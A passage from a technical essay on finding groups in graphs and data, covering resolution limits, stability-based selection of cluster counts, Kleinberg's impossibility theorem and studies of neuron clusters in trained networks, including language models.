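All the cliques in the ring are the same size, which makes it easy for a single $\gamma$ to suit them. Suppose instead that a graph contains both small and large cliques with few links between them. Separating two small cliques joined by one link requires $\gamma > 2L/d_{\text{small}}^2$. A large clique starts to break up when $\gamma$ reaches roughly $2L/d_{\text{large}}$, because the expected share of links inside it then exceeds the actual share. A value of $\gamma$ that meets both requirements exists only if

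$$d_{\text{small}}^2 > d_{\text{large}}$$

The number of links in the whole graph cancels out, so this problem is distinct from the resolution limit and also arises in small graphs. *An upper bound on community size in scalable community detection* (2011) gives an example with one clique of 16 nodes and four cliques of 4 nodes each. At $\gamma = 1.5$ the large clique has already split into single nodes, while the small ones separate only at a higher value.

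Xiang and Hu (2011), in *Limitation of multi-resolution methods in community detection*, derived this condition and tested it on rings with six large cliques and twelve small ones of six nodes each. When the large cliques had 16 nodes, the best partition recovered all 18 cliques for $\gamma$ between about 1.8 and 7.6. When they had 48 nodes, the large cliques broke up at a $\gamma$ of about 6.2, but the small ones didn't separate until about 13.6. Between these values, every group in the best partition was wrong, even though a person could easily pick out all 18 cliques.

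Large groups that aren't cliques break up even sooner. A random graph has no real subgroups, but some way of cutting it in half always crosses fewer links than average, and splitting it there increases modularity when $\gamma$ is high enough. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) considers two 13-node cliques and a random group whose nodes have 100 links each on average, with one link between each pair of groups. Once the random group has more than about 230 nodes, no $\gamma$ gives the right three groups.

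Lancichinetti and Fortunato then tried larger artificial graphs of 10,000 nodes, in groups of 10 to 1,000. At every $\gamma$, at least 10% of the nodes were in groups that had been wrongly merged or split. A better search wouldn't have helped, because the wrong partitions had higher scores than the right one. Infomap, a method that has no resolution parameter and looks for groups where a random walker lingers, found the right partition in every comparable test with well-separated groups. They suspect that it would also fail on larger graphs, because it too optimises a single total.

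Their results extend to the constant Potts model. Two five-node cliques joined by one link have a density of 0.04 between them, so separating them requires a $\gamma$ above 0.04. If the same network also contains a group of 600 nodes, each linked to 20 others in the group, that group's internal density is only 0.033, so any $\gamma$ that separates the cliques also breaks up the larger group.

All these methods do well when groups are similar in size. In graphs whose groups had between 10 and 50 nodes, or between 20 and 100, the best setting of $\gamma$ gave results at least as good as Infomap's. But mechanisms in a neural network need not be similar in size. If one mechanism uses ten neurons and another uses a thousand, a scan might find no plateau that contains both, even though each is a clear group.

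One remedy is to judge each group by its own plateau. Ashourvan, Telesford and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-scale detection of hierarchical community architecture in structural and functional brain networks*, made copies of a graph, assigned each copy a different $\gamma$, and linked every node to itself in the neighbouring copies. They then partitioned all the copies together, so that a group could persist through some and split in others. Their test graph had nested clusters of 3, 9 and 27 nodes, some more strongly connected than others. In an ordinary scan, the partition was fairly stable between $\gamma = 9$ and 15 but revealed little of the hierarchy. When the copies were linked, large clusters branched into smaller ones, and the strongly connected clusters persisted to higher values of $\gamma$. The drawback is that the method adds another parameter, the strength of the links between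 copies.

### Plateaus in real networks

The best-known success of scanning is on data from a karate club whose 34 members split into two groups after a dispute. Maximising modularity on their friendship graph gives four groups. When Arenas and colleagues varied $r$, the partition with the longest plateau had two groups, which matched the actual split exactly. They got the same kind of result for a community of 62 dolphins that had divided in two, where ordinary modularity gave five groups.

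*Mesoscopic analysis of networks* (Granell, Gómez and Arenas, 2011) applied the method to measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species. The longest plateau had two groups, because the measurements of two species overlap. The second longest had three, and its most persistent partition matched the species for 94.6% of the flowers. Both partitions describe the data well, but using only the longest plateau would have left two species merged.

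They also studied the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, using 297 connected neurons. The standard setting, $r = 0$, gave five communities. Shai, Stanley and colleagues (2017) point out in *Case studies in network community detection* that the five mostly correspond to locations along the worm's body, which isn't surprising, since nearby neurons are more likely to connect. Granell and colleagues then tried 1,000 values of $r$ from zero upwards, and the most persistent partition was finer than the standard one.

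To find out what the finer groups might do, they used the whole scan rather than a single partition. They recorded how often each pair of neurons shared a group, giving more weight to longer plateaus, and kept the pairs that did so at least 60% of the time. This left nine small groups. From the literature on each neuron, they tentatively assigned functions to eight of the groups, such as moving the head or backing away from a touch, but could not determine a function for the ninth.

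The case shows that the standard setting can miss the most persistent scale in a real nervous system, but it is weaker evidence that the finer groups are functional units. Granell and colleagues chose the 60% threshold to keep the groups below ten neurons, so the size of the groups was partly their decision. They assigned functions after seeing the groups and didn't check how easily they could have given similar labels to random groups of the same size. Many of the worm's neurons also take part in several functions, which makes a plausible label easier to find. Shai and colleagues describe the result as a starting point for research, and say it is "not at all clear" how to interpret the different numbers of communities that resolution parameters give in general.

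### Graphs with no preferred scale

Some graphs have clear groups at every scale and no reason to prefer one scale over another. For example, 729 nodes can be arranged in groups of three, those groups in nines, the nines in 27s, and so on up to the whole graph. Two nodes are linked with weight 1 if the smallest group they share has three nodes, 0.1 if it has nine, 0.01 if it has 27, and so on, falling by a factor of ten at each level. This graph is *self-similar*, meaning that each level looks like the one below it apart from a constant factor.

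In the constant Potts model, the best partition is the threes for $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 1, the nines between 0.01 and 0.1, and the 27s between 0.001 and 0.01. Each plateau spans a factor of ten, and each is as stable as a plateau can be, since a single partition has the highest score throughout. A scan of this graph would correctly show several scales, but none of them is the main one. On a linear axis, the threes would wrongly look like the main scale, because their plateau would take up 90% of the axis.

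Graphs built by repeating a pattern can also have less regular plateaus. Arenas and colleagues scanned a hierarchical graph of 125 nodes and found long plateaus at 5 and 25 groups, as its construction suggests. The longest plateau was at 26 groups, where the partition was the same as the 25-group one except that the graph's main hub had its own group.

The plateaus can also get so short that successive scales are hard to tell apart. Above the level of single cliques, the ring's only structure is that each clique has two neighbours. Groups of $k$ neighbouring cliques are best over a range of $\gamma$ that spans a factor of $(k+1)/(k-1)$, which is 3 for pairs but only 1.2 for groups of ten, and one can shift the boundaries around the ring without changing the score. The clique is therefore the only scale that stands out in the ring. In a messier graph, even a long plateau may not reflect real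 structure, since random graphs can produce plateaus too.

### Choosing a hierarchy by description length

Scanning produces many partitions, and a *stochastic block model* gives a way to choose among them. It treats the graph as the result of a random process in which the probability of a link between two nodes depends only on which groups they belong to. Under the principle of *minimum description length* (MDL), the best partition is the one that describes the graph in the fewest bits. The total includes the bits needed to list the groups, to record how many links there are within and between them, and to specify the exact links given those counts. Adding groups reduces the bits needed to specify the links but increases the bits needed for the groups and the counts.

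This approach can also miss groups that are small relative to the graph. With $B$ groups, there are $B(B+1)/2$ counts to record, most of which are zero in a sparse graph. If the code treats every possible table of counts as equally likely, describing the ring of 30 cliques takes about 26 fewer bits with separate cliques than with pairs. With 40 cliques, pairs take about 15 fewer bits, so the method merges cliques, as modularity does. Such a model can find at most about $\sqrt{N}$ groups in a sparse graph of $N$ nodes.

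Tiago Peixoto's *nested stochastic block model*, published in 2014, compresses the table. It treats the groups as the nodes of a smaller graph, with the counts as its links, and fits another block model to that graph. It repeats this until only one group is left, choosing the number of levels and the groups at each level to minimise the total number of bits. This raises the limit to about $N/\log N$ groups. On the ring of 40 cliques, once levels are added that group the cliques in pairs and then in fours, keeping the cliques separate takes about 200 fewer bits than merging them in pairs.

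No one has to choose $\gamma$, and groups at the same level can differ in size, but the result still depends on several assumptions. Like most methods of its kind, the basic model puts each node in exactly one group per level. Betzel notes that block models can be extended to let groups overlap. The model also assumes that links within a block fall at random, apart from differences in degree in some versions. If a group has an internal pattern that the model can't express, splitting the group may be the shortest way to describe it. For a weighted graph, such as a graph of neurons, the user also has to assume a distribution for the weights, and a poor choice can create groups that serve only to fit that distribution.

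At the upper levels, pairing the cliques helps compress the table, but both pairings take exactly the same number of bits, so neither is a property of the ring. MDL can also select a hierarchy without selecting a level within it. If the nested model divided a network's neurons into 400 groups at the bottom level, 60 at the next and 8 at the top, an analyst who wanted a single number of mechanisms would still have to choose one of the three.

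## When a stable clustering is evidence of real structure

The scans in the previous section used agreement between repeated runs as a sign that a scale was real. Statisticians use the same idea to choose the number of groups when clustering data points, such as patients described by their gene activity. *Clustering stability* is how little a clustering changes when someone draws a new sample of the data or reruns the algorithm. Statisticians hope that only the right number of groups gives the same clustering every time. This works under some conditions, but a wrong number can provably be perfectly stable too.

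### The standard procedure

Lange, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Stability-Based Validation of Clustering Solutions*, gave the procedure its standard form. For each candidate number of groups $k$, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Split the data at random into two halves of equal size.
2. Cluster each half into $k$ groups.
3. Train a classifier on the groups from the first half and use it to predict a group for each point in the second half.
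4. Count the share of points in the second half whose predicted group differs from the group that clustering gave them.
5. Repeat with many random splits and take the average.
6. Divide this average by the one that random labels would give.

The preferred $k$ is the one with the lowest result. The two halves share no points because shared points would inflate the agreement. In step 4, the analyst first matches the labels in whichever way gives the most agreement, since one run may call a group "1" and another may call the same group "2". Step 6 is needed because the raw score depends on $k$. After matching, random labels disagree on at most half the points with two groups but on up to 90% with ten.

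An earlier paper by Lange, Braun and colleagues, *Stability-Based Model Selection*, applied this to gene activity in 72 leukaemia samples. The most stable number of groups was three, and these matched three known types of leukaemia for 66 of the samples. Two of those types are subtypes of the same disease, so two groups would also have been medically correct.

Other versions change the data differently. *A stability based method for discovering structure in clustered data* (Ben-Hur, Elisseeff and Guyon) clusters overlapping subsamples and compares the results on the points they share. Some researchers add noise. Von Luxburg (2010) points out in *Clustering Stability* that too large a change can destroy the structure one is looking for, while too small a change makes every result look stable. PyGenStability changes only the random seed, not the data, so it tests only the search.

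### Measuring disagreement

The share of mismatched points in step 4 is called the *minimal matching distance*. For two clusterings $C$ and $C'$ of the same $n$ points, it is

$$d(C, C') = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[ C(x_i) \neq \pi(C'(x_i)) \right]$$

where $\pi$ runs over all the ways of matching the labels. The other common measure is the *variation of information*:

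$$VI(C, C') = H(C \mid C') + H(C' \mid C)$$

Here $H(C \mid C')$ is the average number of bits needed to say which group of $C$ a point belongs to, given its group in $C'$.

The ring of 30 cliques, for example, has two equally good partitions into pairs of neighbouring cliques. If we know a node's pair in one partition, it is equally likely to be in either of two pairs in the other. This is one bit of uncertainty in each direction, so the variation of information is 2 bits. Dividing by the $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits needed to specify a node's place in both partitions gives the normalised value of 0.41 in the previous section. The minimal matching distance between the partitions is 0.5.

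Splitting a group in half changes the variation of information by as many bits as the group's share of the points, however the other points are grouped. *Comparing Clusterings* (Meilă, 2005) proves that no measure can have this property, add up consistently over successive splits and mergers, and also have a fixed maximum. Normalising gives a maximum, but the same split then changes the measure less when the rest of the partition is more complicated. In either form, small groups barely affect the total. If a group holds 1% of the neurons, splitting it in half changes the variation of information by only 0.01 bits, so a partition can look stable even when its smallest groups appear and disappear.

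### Comparing with a null model

Dividing by the score for random labels puts different values of $k$ on a common scale, but it doesn't show whether the data have any clusters. One can check this by running the whole procedure on artificial data without clusters and seeing whether the clusterings of the real data are more stable. *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (Vinh, Epps and Bailey, 2010) discusses a related correction for the agreement expected by chance between two clusterings.

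A common way to make the artificial data is to shuffle each measurement separately across the points. This preserves the distribution of each measurement but removes the dependence between measurements. But it can miss real clusters. Suppose the points form four equal clusters at the corners of a square. Their horizontal and vertical positions are independent, so shuffling them gives the same four clusters. The clustering of the real data would then look no more stable than that of the shuffled data, even though the clusters are obvious. Drawing points uniformly from the whole square would give a better comparison.

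Von Luxburg describes several such corrections but knows of no thorough comparison between them. In her experience they often make no difference, though she says she did not study this systematically.

### Why the wrong number can be stable

*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) analyses clustering with unlimited data and an algorithm that always finds the best solution. It covers methods that minimise an objective, such as *k-means*, which places $k$ centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. The paper proves that such a method is perfectly stable if the objective has a unique best solution, and unstable if there are several best solutions and a symmetry of the data turns each into another. Neither condition involves the correct number of clusters.

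The first part holds because, with enough data, the objective measured on a sample is close to its value for the whole population. The best clustering of each sample is therefore nearly the best for the population, and if the population has a single best clustering, two samples must both give something close to it. If the population instead has several symmetric best clusterings, chance differences between the samples determine which one each sample gives.

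Suppose three tight clusters of equal size lie on a line at positions 0, 2 and 10. Merging two clusters a distance $D$ apart adds $D^2/6$ to the k-means objective. With $k = 2$, merging the close pair adds about 0.7, while merging the clusters at 2 and 10 adds about 10.7. The best solution will therefore merge the close pair on any reasonable sample, so the clustering with $k = 2$ is stable even though there are three clusters, and so is the clustering with $k = 3$.

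If the same clusters are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, $k = 2$ allows three equally good mergers, so two samples give different ones two thirds of the time. Different mergers disagree on a third of the points, so the average disagreement is $\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.22$. Two is the wrong number of clusters in both arrangements, but the clustering is unstable only in the symmetric one.

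Symmetry can also make a sensible number of clusters unstable. The four clusters at the corners of a square could come from two independent yes-or-no properties. Dividing the points by either property is reasonable, but $k = 2$ is unstable because the two divisions are equally good. If the square is slightly longer in one direction, $k = 2$ becomes stable given enough data, because the best division always separates the points along that direction, even though the other property is just as real.

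More data can make a clustering with the wrong number of clusters more stable, and so make an analyst more confident in it. Ben-David and colleagues describe points spread evenly over two separate intervals of equal length. With $k = 3$, one interval has to be split, and if both hold the same share of the points, splitting either is equally good. If one holds 51% and the other 49%, splitting the fuller interval is slightly better. By a normal approximation, clusterings of two 100-point samples will then split different intervals roughly half the time. With samples of 10,000 points this happens about 17% of the time, and with samples of 100,000 almost never.

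A clustering can be stable even when the data has no clusters. If points are spread evenly over a single interval, the best solution for any $k$ is to cut the interval into $k$ equal pieces, so the clustering is stable for every $k$.

The result also covers spectral clustering, which researchers use on graphs of neurons. Modularity can behave similarly. In the ring of 30 cliques, slightly strengthening one link between cliques breaks the tie between the two pairings. An exact search would then return the same 15 pairs every time, although the correct number of clusters is 30. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that it is "the exception rather than the rule" for stability to find the right number of clusters.

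### Why stability can still be informative

Von Luxburg, who helped prove the theorem, later argued that its pessimistic reading is mostly an artefact of the ideal setting. Real samples are finite, and the usual k-means algorithm doesn't always find the best solution. It starts with $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The result can be a *local optimum*, a solution that these steps can't improve even though a better one exists.

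With finite data, the boundaries between clusters shift a little from sample to sample. If the number of clusters $k$ is too large, at least one boundary has to cut through a real cluster, so a small shift moves many points from one cluster to another. If $k$ is right, the boundaries can run through nearly empty space. The disagreement between clusterings from different samples shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the sample size $n$ grows, but it can still be several times larger for one $k$ than for another.

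A stable clustering can have boundaries that run through dense regions of the data. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) constructed examples, although von Luxburg considers them rather artificial. Ben-David and von Luxburg also showed that, without strong assumptions about the data, the stability measured on a finite sample isn't guaranteed to be close to its true value.

Von Luxburg expects local optima to matter more. If the clusters are well separated and each one contains at least one starting centre, the centres tend to stay in the clusters where they started. When there are more centres than clusters, the result depends on which clusters get the extra centres, and this changes from run to run.

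Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg (2009), in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, proved a simple case of this for two bell-shaped clusters on a line, with unlimited data and at least 20% of the points in the smaller cluster. With two centres, the algorithm is stable if the clusters are 7 standard deviations apart and one centre starts near the middle of each. With three centres and clusters 14.5 standard deviations apart, it splits one cluster in half of the runs and the other cluster in the rest, provided that the extra centre is equally likely to start in either. This instability correctly shows that three is the wrong number, but it appears only because the real algorithm sometimes splits the smaller cluster. An ideal algorithm would always split the larger one, and three would look stable.

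The argument doesn't help when $k$ is too small. In the example with clusters at 0, 2 and 10, the real algorithm merges the first two from any pair of starting points, so the wrong number of clusters stays stable. Von Luxburg also gives an example with three round clusters, where one pair is 10 units apart and another is 14 units apart. With $k = 2$ and clusters of equal size, k-means nearly always merged the closer pair. When one cluster in that pair had 60% of the points, k-means sometimes merged the pair 14 units apart, although merging the closer pair was still the better solution. So whether too small a $k$ looks stable can depend on details like the relative sizes of the clusters.

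There are several other conditions:

- The clusters must be well separated and have a shape that the method can represent. K-means can represent compact blobs but not rings, for instance.
- The starting points must cover all the clusters. If the algorithm picks three random points from three equal clusters, each cluster gets one only 22% of the time. For ten clusters this falls to 0.04%, so k-means needs a more careful way to choose them.
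- There must be few clusters, closer to ten than to a hundred, and $k$ must be of a similar size.

Even under these conditions, the general claim is a conjecture, and nobody knows whether it holds for algorithms very different from k-means. Decomposing a language model into thousands of parts is far outside the range where anyone has shown that stability indicates the right number of parts.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

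A more general doubt concerns whether any method could find the natural groups in every data set. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered methods that take the distances between points and return a partition. He proposed three requirements:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the partition. It shouldn't matter whether one measures in miles or kilometres.
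- *Richness*: for every possible partition, there are some distances for which the method returns it.
- *Consistency*: if points in the same group move closer together, or points in different groups move further apart, the partition stays the same.

No method meets all three. Suppose one did. By richness, some set of distances $d_1$ puts every point in its own group, and another set $d_2$ puts them all in one group. Multiply $d_2$ by a number $\lambda$ large enough that every distance in $\lambda d_2$ exceeds the matching distance in $d_1$. Going from $d_1$ to $\lambda d_2$ then only increases distances between groups, because each group has only one point. By consistency, $\lambda d_2$ must also put every point in its own group, and by scale invariance so must $d_2$. But $d_2$ puts them all in one group, which is a contradiction.

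The problem extends beyond these extreme partitions. Imagine points grouped into cubicles and cubicles grouped into rooms, with tiny distances within a cubicle, moderate ones between cubicles in the same room and huge ones between rooms. Suppose a consistent method returns the rooms for one data set and the cubicles for another. If the three kinds of distance differ enough, our points are a more clear-cut version of the first data set when measured in one unit, and of the second when measured in another. Because the method is consistent, it must then return rooms in one unit and cubicles in the other, which violates scale invariance. So a method that is both consistent and scale-invariant cannot return a partition for one data set and a finer version of that partition for another.

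Any two of the requirements are compatible. *Single linkage* starts with every point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Three rules for when to stop each violate a different requirement. Stopping at a fixed number of groups violates richness, stopping at a fixed distance violates scale invariance, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data violates consistency. The analyst must also choose the number, distance or fraction.

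The theorem is about a single rule that has to work for every data set. A particular data set can still have obvious groups, so the theorem doesn't rule out natural scales. It also depends on consistency, which is less reasonable than it first seems. Ackerman and Ben-David point out in *Measures of Clustering Quality* that moving groups apart can create new and better groups. In their example, six clusters move into three well-separated pairs. Three groups then describe the data better than six, but consistency would forbid a method from switching to three.

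They propose scoring partitions instead of requiring a method to return one. Consistency then means only that moving points in the same group closer together and moving different groups farther apart never worsens that partition's score, though another partition's score may improve more. The requirements are then compatible. One measure that satisfies them is the *relative margin*. It uses one point in each group as a centre and divides each other point's distance from the nearest centre by its distance from the second nearest. The score is the lowest average ratio that any choice of centres gives, and lower scores are better.

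For example, take six pairs of points on a line, with 1 unit between the points in a pair and 10 units from the start of one pair to the start of the next. Then move the pairs two by two, so that the three sets of two pairs start 1,000 units apart. The relative margins are as follows:

| Partition | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Six groups | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Three groups | 0.35 | 0.007 |

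The six groups are as good as before, but the three groups are now much better. With a score like this, the scale that scores best can therefore change when the data change.

Ackerman and Ben-David warn that the objectives that clustering algorithms minimise usually can't do this. The k-means objective, for example, nearly always improves when another centre is added, so it can't be used to choose the number of centres. More than one measure meets their requirements, so the analyst still has to decide what kind of group to look for. One such measure is based on the largest gap one has to cross to get from point to point within a group, which suits stretched-out clusters better than the relative margin does.

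### Reading a stability curve

If a decomposition keeps changing between runs, the parts found in any single run are poor candidates for the network's own mechanisms. This conclusion applies only to the method used, and a different method may still find stable parts. Lange and colleagues tested their stability procedure on data forming three concentric rings. K-means was most stable when one of its clusters matched the inner ring. A method that can follow curved shapes was much more stable overall, and was most stable at three clusters, the correct number. The rings were real clusters, so the instability of k-means was evidence only against using k-means on those data.

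The average can also hide why runs disagree. In the square example, two runs with $k = 2$ either agree almost completely or disagree about half the points. Ben-Hur and colleagues recommend plotting a histogram of the disagreements, which here would show two separate peaks. These peaks suggest that each run finds one of a few good partitions, all worth examining. A broad spread would suggest that the method finds no particular partition.

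Low disagreement is harder to interpret. It could mean that $k$ is right, that $k$ is too small, or that the data has no clusters but the objective still has a unique best solution. Comparing with a null model helps identify the third case but not the second, because a clustering that merges two real clusters can be far more stable than any clustering of random data.

Several values of $k$ can also be stable at once. With the clusters at 0, 2 and 10, there is no disagreement at $k=2$ or $k=3$, so a tie-breaking rule has to decide. The *reval* software package (Landi, Mandelli and Lombardo, 2020) picks the larger number, which is right here. But if one cluster were slightly wider than the others, an ideal algorithm with enough data would also be stable at $k=4$, and the same rule would pick four. Bertoni and Valentini criticise the classical methods for failing to detect structure at several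 levels at once and for not testing statistical significance. Reporting every $k$ that is clearly more stable than the null model is therefore better than reporting only the best one. A curve with a single clear dip would show that the method reliably returns the same parts at that setting, but showing that the scale is privileged in the network itself would still require separate evidence, such as the effects of ablating the parts.

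## Groups found in the wiring and activity of trained networks

The discussion so far has taken the graph as given. In a social network, people are the nodes and friendships are the links. Anyone partitioning a trained neural network must first decide what counts as a node, what counts as a link and how strong each link is. These decisions can change the number of groups before anyone sets a resolution parameter.

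### Turning a network into a graph

The choice of nodes limits how fine the groups can be. Researchers have used single neurons, attention heads, whole weight matrices, and the "experts" of mixture-of-experts models, which are blocks of neurons that each process only some of the tokens, as nodes. If the nodes are weight matrices with millions of parameters each, no partition can isolate a mechanism made of six neurons.

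The simplest links between neurons are the absolute values of the weights connecting them. Neurons in the same layer have no weights between them, so a tightly linked group must span at least two layers. Correlations between activations can link any two neurons, so groups based on them can also lie within one layer.

A network's weights show which routes information could take through it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) scores the possible routes in seven language models from their weights alone, by how closely the directions one component writes to match those another reads from. Activations show what happens on a particular set of inputs, so a graph of their correlations can change when the texts change, even though the model stays the same.

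Even with the same nodes and measurements, the way one converts measurements into link strengths can affect which groups are found. Suppose a layer has four large, equal groups of neurons, A, B, C and D. The correlation between two neurons is 0.8 within a group, 0.4 between A and B or between C and D, and 0.1 otherwise. Modularity merges A and B if the average link between them is stronger than expected. If the correlations are used directly as link strengths, the expected strength is $(0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.35$. The average link between A and B is 0.4, so they merge, as do C and D, which leaves two groups.

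Squaring the correlations, as *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* does, changes the link between A and B to 0.16 and the expected strength to $(0.64 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01)/4 = 0.205$. The highest-scoring partition now has four groups. Dropping all correlations below 0.5 would have the same effect. Analysts often drop weak links this way. *Router Prior Bias* (2026) keeps the strongest 10% of links between experts and repeats the analysis with 5%, 15% and 20%.

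The sign of a correlation also matters. If the correlation between A and B were −0.4, neurons in A would tend to be quiet when those in B were active. Squaring the correlation or taking its absolute value would treat this opposition as similarity. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) keeps the signs and uses a version of modularity that penalises negative links inside a group, which would keep A and B in separate groups.

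Information flows through a network in one direction, but most of these studies use undirected graphs, which treat a neuron's links from the previous layer the same as its links to the next.

### Clusters in the weights

The best-known early studies of such graphs are by Daniel Filan and colleagues. For *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, they trained small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, then removed 90% of the weights. They used spectral clustering to divide each network into four clusters and compared its normalised cut with those of 320 copies with weights shuffled within each layer. They counted a network as clusterable if its cut was lower than those of all 320 copies.

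| Training images | Clusterable without dropout | Clusterable with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step. Of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without it, five were less clusterable than every one of their shuffled copies. These networks classified only about 42% of new images correctly, so they may not be typical.

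Even the positive results are small in absolute terms. In MNIST networks trained without dropout, an average of 50% of a cluster's link weight connected it to the rest of the network, compared with 51% in the shuffled copies. With dropout, the average was 46%, compared with 51% in the shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues called the trained networks "still rather monolithic".

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* extends the comparison to larger networks, with 12 clusters. Before pruning, only one of 25 VGG-type networks trained on CIFAR-10 was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled copies. After pruning, this was true of nine of the ten networks trained with dropout and none of the other 15. Some networks were far less clusterable than chance. In unpruned networks trained without dropout or any penalty on the weights, an average of 68% of a cluster's link weight was on links to other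 clusters, compared with 32% in the shuffled copies. Results were more consistent for six published networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Five were more clusterable than all 100 of their shuffled copies and the sixth was more clusterable than 99, although the margins were again small.

Some of this clustering seems to come from what a network learns. Networks trained on random images with random labels were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies when they failed to learn the labels. When the training set was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were clusterable. Filan and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. These networks differed more from their shuffled copies when the task was to add two unrelated digits than when both halves showed the same digit, as you would expect if different groups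 of neurons processed the two halves.

However, these experiments can't show whether there is a natural number of clusters, because the researchers chose the number in advance. Results with 4, 7 and 10 clusters were similar to those with 12, but with 2 clusters no network was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies. This may be because shuffling preserves the total weight in each layer, so a partition that separates early layers from late ones has the same normalised cut before and after shuffling. If that is the best way to divide a network in two, the network can't be more clusterable than its shuffled copies.

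One could look for the number of clusters at which a network differs most from its shuffled copies. With 4, 7, 10 and 12 clusters, pruned MNIST networks trained without dropout differed by about 2.5, 6, 7 and 10 standard deviations, so the difference was still growing at the largest number tried. Those trained with dropout differed by about 10, 21, 24 and 23. Neither series has a clear peak, and a larger difference could just mean that the test is more sensitive with more clusters.

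*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* tests whether clusters have a function by removing a cluster's neurons from one layer and comparing the damage with that from removing each of 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. Clusters were among the most damaging sets more often than expected by chance, but they weren't always more damaging on average than the random sets. A few clusters may therefore correspond to mechanisms even if the partition as a whole doesn't.

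### What drives a neuron and what it affects

Two neurons can be similar because the same inputs activate them or because they affect the output in the same way. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether these two kinds of similarity give the same groups. (A different Lange studied clustering stability.) They trained 249 networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, on MNIST and clustered the neurons in each layer by maximising modularity.

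They used eight measures of similarity. Four were "upstream" measures, based on how neurons respond to inputs, such as the covariance of their activations:

$$S^{\text{up}}_{ij} = \left| \mathrm{Cov}(h_i, h_j) \right|$$

The other four were "downstream" measures, based on how neurons affect the output or the loss $L$, for example

$$S^{\text{down}}_{ij} = \left| \text{average of } \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i \, \partial h_j} \right|$$

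where $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and the average is over inputs. This second derivative is large if changing one neuron strongly alters how much the other matters to the loss.

Upstream measures, which compare what drives each neuron, mostly grouped neurons in similar ways, as did downstream measures, which compare what each neuron does. But the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream groups, even in the same layer of the same network. Neither grouping is wrong, but someone who had tried only upstream measures could have mistaken their agreement for evidence of a unique partition.

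Lange, Rolnick and Kording used modularity to set the number of groups, which was rarely more than six for 64 neurons. They doubt that modularity's null model suits this kind of graph, because it was designed for random links between nodes, not similarities between neurons. Much of the agreement among downstream measures also appeared in untrained networks, so it can't reflect learning.

The experiment also suggests why dropout made Filan's networks more clusterable. Dropout sharply raised the modularity score but barely changed the number of groups. Neurons had become near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could replace another when training switched it off. A clear cluster can therefore be a set of redundant neurons rather than neurons that do separate parts of one job.

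### Neuron communities in a language model

The largest search of this kind so far is by Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, using ten million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. They did not decide in advance what the groups should do. Their method has four steps:

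1. For each prompt, find the token the model thinks most likely to come next, $\hat{y}$, and give each MLP neuron the score $\left| h \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right|$, where $h$ is its activation. This estimates how much the log-probability of $\hat{y}$ would change if the neuron were zero. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
2. Link two neurons if they make this list for the same prompts much more often than their separate frequencies predict. The strength of the link is a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the expected count.
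3. Partition the graph with Leiden, a successor to Louvain, using the constant Potts model at six values of $\gamma$ from 32 to 1,024. Keep communities of up to 128 neurons from all six partitions.
4. Test each community by ablation on about nine million new prompts.

Using z-scores prevents frequently listed neurons from all being linked to each other. If two neurons are each listed for 1% of ten million prompts, they will share about 1,000 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. Shilov and colleagues require a z-score of at least 8, so these neurons would need to share at least about 1,250 prompts to be linked.

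The ablation tests compare the model's predictions before and after an intervention, using the KL divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities are identical. A community explains a prompt if three conditions hold for some set of layers:

- Zeroing the community's neurons in those layers changes the prediction a lot (a divergence of at least 0.7).
- Zeroing all other MLP neurons in those layers changes it little (at most 0.2).
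- Zeroing the community along with those other neurons changes it a lot (at least 0.7), which shows that the layers matter for this prediction.

The last two interventions leave in place a few "always on" neurons, which appear on the list for over 20% of prompts. Attention heads and the MLP neurons in all other layers also keep working, so a community that passes explains only what the MLP neurons in the tested layers contribute.

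One community makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Six of its neurons, in six layers between layer 2 and layer 14, are enough for this. Shilov and colleagues tested them on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Zeroing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99. The six layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons in total, but zeroing all of them except these six and four that are always on gave only 0.053. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential", but without the six neurons it ranks "crucial" higher.

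The community is also quite specific. It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts in the new data, and 99.7% of these ended in "an".

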